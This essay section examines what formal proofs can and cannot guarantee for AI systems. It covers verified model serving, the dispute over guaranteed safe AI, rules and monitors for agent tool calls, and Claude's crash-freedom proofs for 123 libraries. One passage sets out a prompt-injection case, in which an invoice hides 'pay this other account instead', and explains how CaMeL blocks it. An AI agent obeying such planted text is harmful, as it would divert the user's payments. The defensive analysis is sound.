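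The main assumption is that the company committed to the model it claims to serve. The commitment is a 6.5 MB file that ties all later proofs to one fixed set of weights. If the company commits to the cheaper model from the start, every proof will be valid and customers will still get the cheaper model. Someone customers trust must therefore have tested the model behind that same commitment.

FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the three agree, so there is no simple answer to which of them a guarantee covers. The team proved in Lean that a slow reference verifier accepts only statements covered by their theorem. The fast C++ verifier agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof, but their agreement in general has not been proved. A person also has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express the intended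 claim. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. This matters less if the verifier is sound, but a faulty generator could still leak information.

If the verifier rejects a proof, the customer learns that something is wrong only after receiving the reply. Checking takes about 17 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). An automated system that acts on replies immediately would need a way to undo its actions.

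Other projects show why the artefact matters. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* uses a feature of the company's blockchain software to show what a proof can miss when the implementation diverges from the proved model. Ten AI agents wrote *lean-zip*, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. *Who Watches the Watchers* reports a buffer overflow (an access beyond the end of reserved memory) in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The proof did not cover the runtime.

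An announcement can also be broader than the result. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system that proves that other programs ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, describes the outcome as strong security properties for certain parts.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

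*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes basing the safety of AI in general on evidence of this kind. It requires a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to prove that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least bound the probability that it doesn't. In the tank example, the world model is the equation for the level together with the limits on demand, and the specification is that the level stays between 1 and 9. ARIA, a British government research agency, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple, to develop this approach.

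In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs need a complete set of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. He argues that even with complete rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. Engineers can calculate how likely a drone is to crash, but he regards the result as an estimate rather than a guarantee.

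Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. In his view, the known laws of physics fully describe everything in ordinary human experience, and each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in those laws. He adds that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be provable.

Other commenters disagreed about the physics. One objected that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, have no general method for deriving them from the basic laws, and leave large margins for effects they can't model. Another thought that a computer with unlimited power could calculate the freezing point of water from the basic laws alone, but probably shared the doubts about formal verification.

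The main difficulty in the tank example seems to be predicting the surroundings, not knowing the basic laws. The equation $x' = x + v - d$ is practically exact, but the engineer can't use physics to work out how much water users will draw tomorrow or whether the lens will fog up. Past measurements can support a limit on demand, but the limit remains an assumption. Dickson's objection therefore seems right for any system whose surroundings include people and weather.

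Dickson's argument has less force inside a computer, where engineers have built the surroundings too, but even there a model can be wrong. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that reads certain memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which the digital model of the chip rules out. He concludes that proofs should extend down to the chip's electrical behaviour. Dickson could cite the same attack as evidence that the model is the weak point.

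Omohundro's aim is also narrower than "safe AI" suggests. When a commenter asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he answered that he was concentrating on infrastructure that AI attacks can't break, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. The commenter thought this useful but incomplete, because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker also welcomes AI that produces verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. The speaker thinks proofs about biology are hopelessly out of reach, because nobody knows what much of human RNA does.

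Since 2024, AI has become far better at writing proofs. Omohundro had relayed a prediction that it would reach PhD level by 2026. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof's 17 million lines of code a day later. They used several independent proof checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

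They also had to certify that the code stated the right theorem. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis is, but there is no comparable agreement on which of an AI's effects on the world are acceptable. A better theorem prover doesn't supply the world model either, so the proposal still lacks both parts that Dickson doubted.

### Rules for a language model's actions

An engineer can specify much more about the software around a language model. Suppose a water company looks after the tank with an agent, which is a language model that acts by calling software tools. The agent reads emails, orders parts and pays suppliers. The text that leads to a payment may be impossible to formalise, but the payment is a short command with an amount and an account number. An ordinary program can check this command before carrying it out, much as the tank's shield checks a pump command.

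| Kind of rule | Example | A bad outcome that the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tool calls | no payment before a person approves it | the agent misdescribes the invoice to that person |
| Limits on numbers | payments of at most £500 a day in total | the agent spends £500 a day on useless parts |
| Flow of data | no text from an email may determine the account | the agent copies a false claim from an email into a report |
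| Correctness of written code | the pump program keeps the level between 1 and 9 | the program pumps when electricity costs most |

These rules are easy to get slightly wrong. The formula $\neg\mathit{pay}\;W\;\mathit{approve}$, with "weak until", forbids payments before the first approval but allows any number afterwards. To require a new approval for each payment, the engineer has to add

$$G(\mathit{pay} \to X(\neg\mathit{pay}\;W\;\mathit{approve})).$$

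A limit of £200 per payment doesn't stop the agent from making ten payments of £200, so the monitor has to track the day's total.

Rules can also conflict. *Preparing for Super-Reactivity* (Harel and Marron, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that must obey the speed limit and follow the leader of a convoy, who is speeding. If the water company's agent must pay every invoice within a day but must not pay without approval, it can't guarantee both, because approval may not come in time. A synthesis tool would report these rules as unrealizable before anyone deployed the agent.

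*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In tests, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code, and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. When a language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the robots' rules instead, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but they caught only 71% of the dangerous ones.

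To control data flow, a monitor has to track where the account number came from as well as check each command. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which splits the work between two language models. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from the pump supplier. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and pays the account on file. The second model reads the invoice and returns the amount, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call.

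If an attacker has hidden the sentence "pay this other account instead" in the invoice, only the second model reads it, so it can't change the plan. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks for testing such attacks, while an undefended system solved 84%. Seven percentage points seem a small loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on either model resisting the attack. But the guarantee only controls where the data can go and doesn't ensure that the data is correct. If the invoice lists £2,000 instead of £200, the second model will return £2,000, and only a limit on the amount can stop the payment.

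A commenter on Dickson's article explains what seems to be the deepest limit of such rules. Engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it never sends a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, they would have to describe every other system the program might affect, including faults nobody has discovered. They could forbid all outside contact, but then the agent couldn't pay suppliers. The same difficulty arises with people, since no rule about tool calls determines whether a correctly addressed, approved email will mislead its reader.

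### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

The code that a model writes or repairs is the part of such a system where proofs have advanced furthest. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed large numbers of generated inputs to a program and report any crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the researchers turned each test into a statement about all inputs below a certain size:

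$$\forall p:\ \mathrm{size}(p) < 64\ \mathrm{MB} \;\to\; \text{the program exits normally on } p$$

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved within a few weeks that 239 entry points in 123 libraries exit normally on every input below 64 MB. Exiting normally rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code). Testing could not have covered all of these inputs, because there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ of them.

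Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose small trusted kernel checked them. They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of about 750,000 per entry point. Earlier projects took experts years. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, mention CompCert, a verified C compiler with roughly 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of code. Nobody has to read the 180 million lines because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects invalid proofs.

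Trying to prove the statements also exposed bugs that tests had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several, including one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code, so those proofs don't apply to the old version.

The study answers the question about the artefact unusually well because its proofs are about compiled machine code, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate them. But the code is for RISC-V processors, and most laptops and phones use processors that need different machine code. The proofs also assume a fixed amount of memory, a model of how Linux behaves, and a single-threaded program that contains all its libraries. With an input of 65 MB or with two threads, the guarantee no longer holds and the program may crash as before.

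A reviewer has to trust Rocq's kernel, the models of the processor and of Linux, and the 239 statements. Anthropic has invited others to check the work and is publishing some of it, including trusted components and the proofs for programs that needed no repair.

The absence of crashes is a weak property compared with full correctness. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would satisfy it. Brun and colleagues call it an implicit specification, one that people expect of almost any program without writing it down. The researchers could cover 123 libraries quickly because they didn't have to work out what each library was for.

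### Why the model itself remains unproved

The program that runs a language model is ordinary code, so Claude could presumably prove that it never crashes. With more work, it might even prove that the program multiplies its matrices within a stated rounding error. Neither proof would depend on what the weights contain. In the tank example, a verified program would still return 86 cm for water at 89 cm if the network's weights lead to that answer. We could write down the property these proofs leave out for the tank, because the true level is a number. Nobody has a formula for "gives honest advice", and even if somebody wrote one, current verifiers could not handle a network as large as a language model.

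Another route is to replace the network with a program that can be proved correct. In *Provably Safe AI*, also published by FAR.AI, a speaker describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted its algorithm as a Python program, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof is about the extracted program, so it helps only if that program replaces the network, and it was possible because everyone agrees on what addition is. Similarly, an engineer can have a language model write the tank's pump controller once, prove the controller correct, and then run it without the language model.

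### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

As proofs become cheaper, more of the remaining work lies in deciding what to prove. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule about its intended behaviour, often without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, with the model Claude Mythos 5:

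| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |

The difference probably overstates how much a specification helps in practice. The researchers supplied exactly the rule that the code broke, which also narrowed the model's search, whereas a programmer would have to write down every rule without knowing which one matters. Newer models are also better at working out the rules themselves. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this progress may come from memory, because Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found zero, one and five.

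Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the trusted base (the definitions and statements that people have to review) was harder than producing the proofs. The work also revealed that, in 30 pages of mathematics, the company had claimed a stronger secrecy property than its protocol had.

Specifying a system takes little work when something else already serves as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes the translation of Rocq programs into Lean, where the original program determines what the translation must do. Once a person has defined how to generate the specification for any such task, further translations need no additional review. The company claims a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. The fuzz tests served a similar purpose in the study of 123 libraries. The water company's agent has no such reference, so somebody has to decide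 what its rules should forbid and write them from scratch.

Every later check can miss a mistake made at this stage. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 290 machine-checked files with its mathematical papers in October 2026, and that about 38 of them did not state the theorem claimed in the corresponding paper. Novaknown is a minor news site, so the exact count may be wrong.
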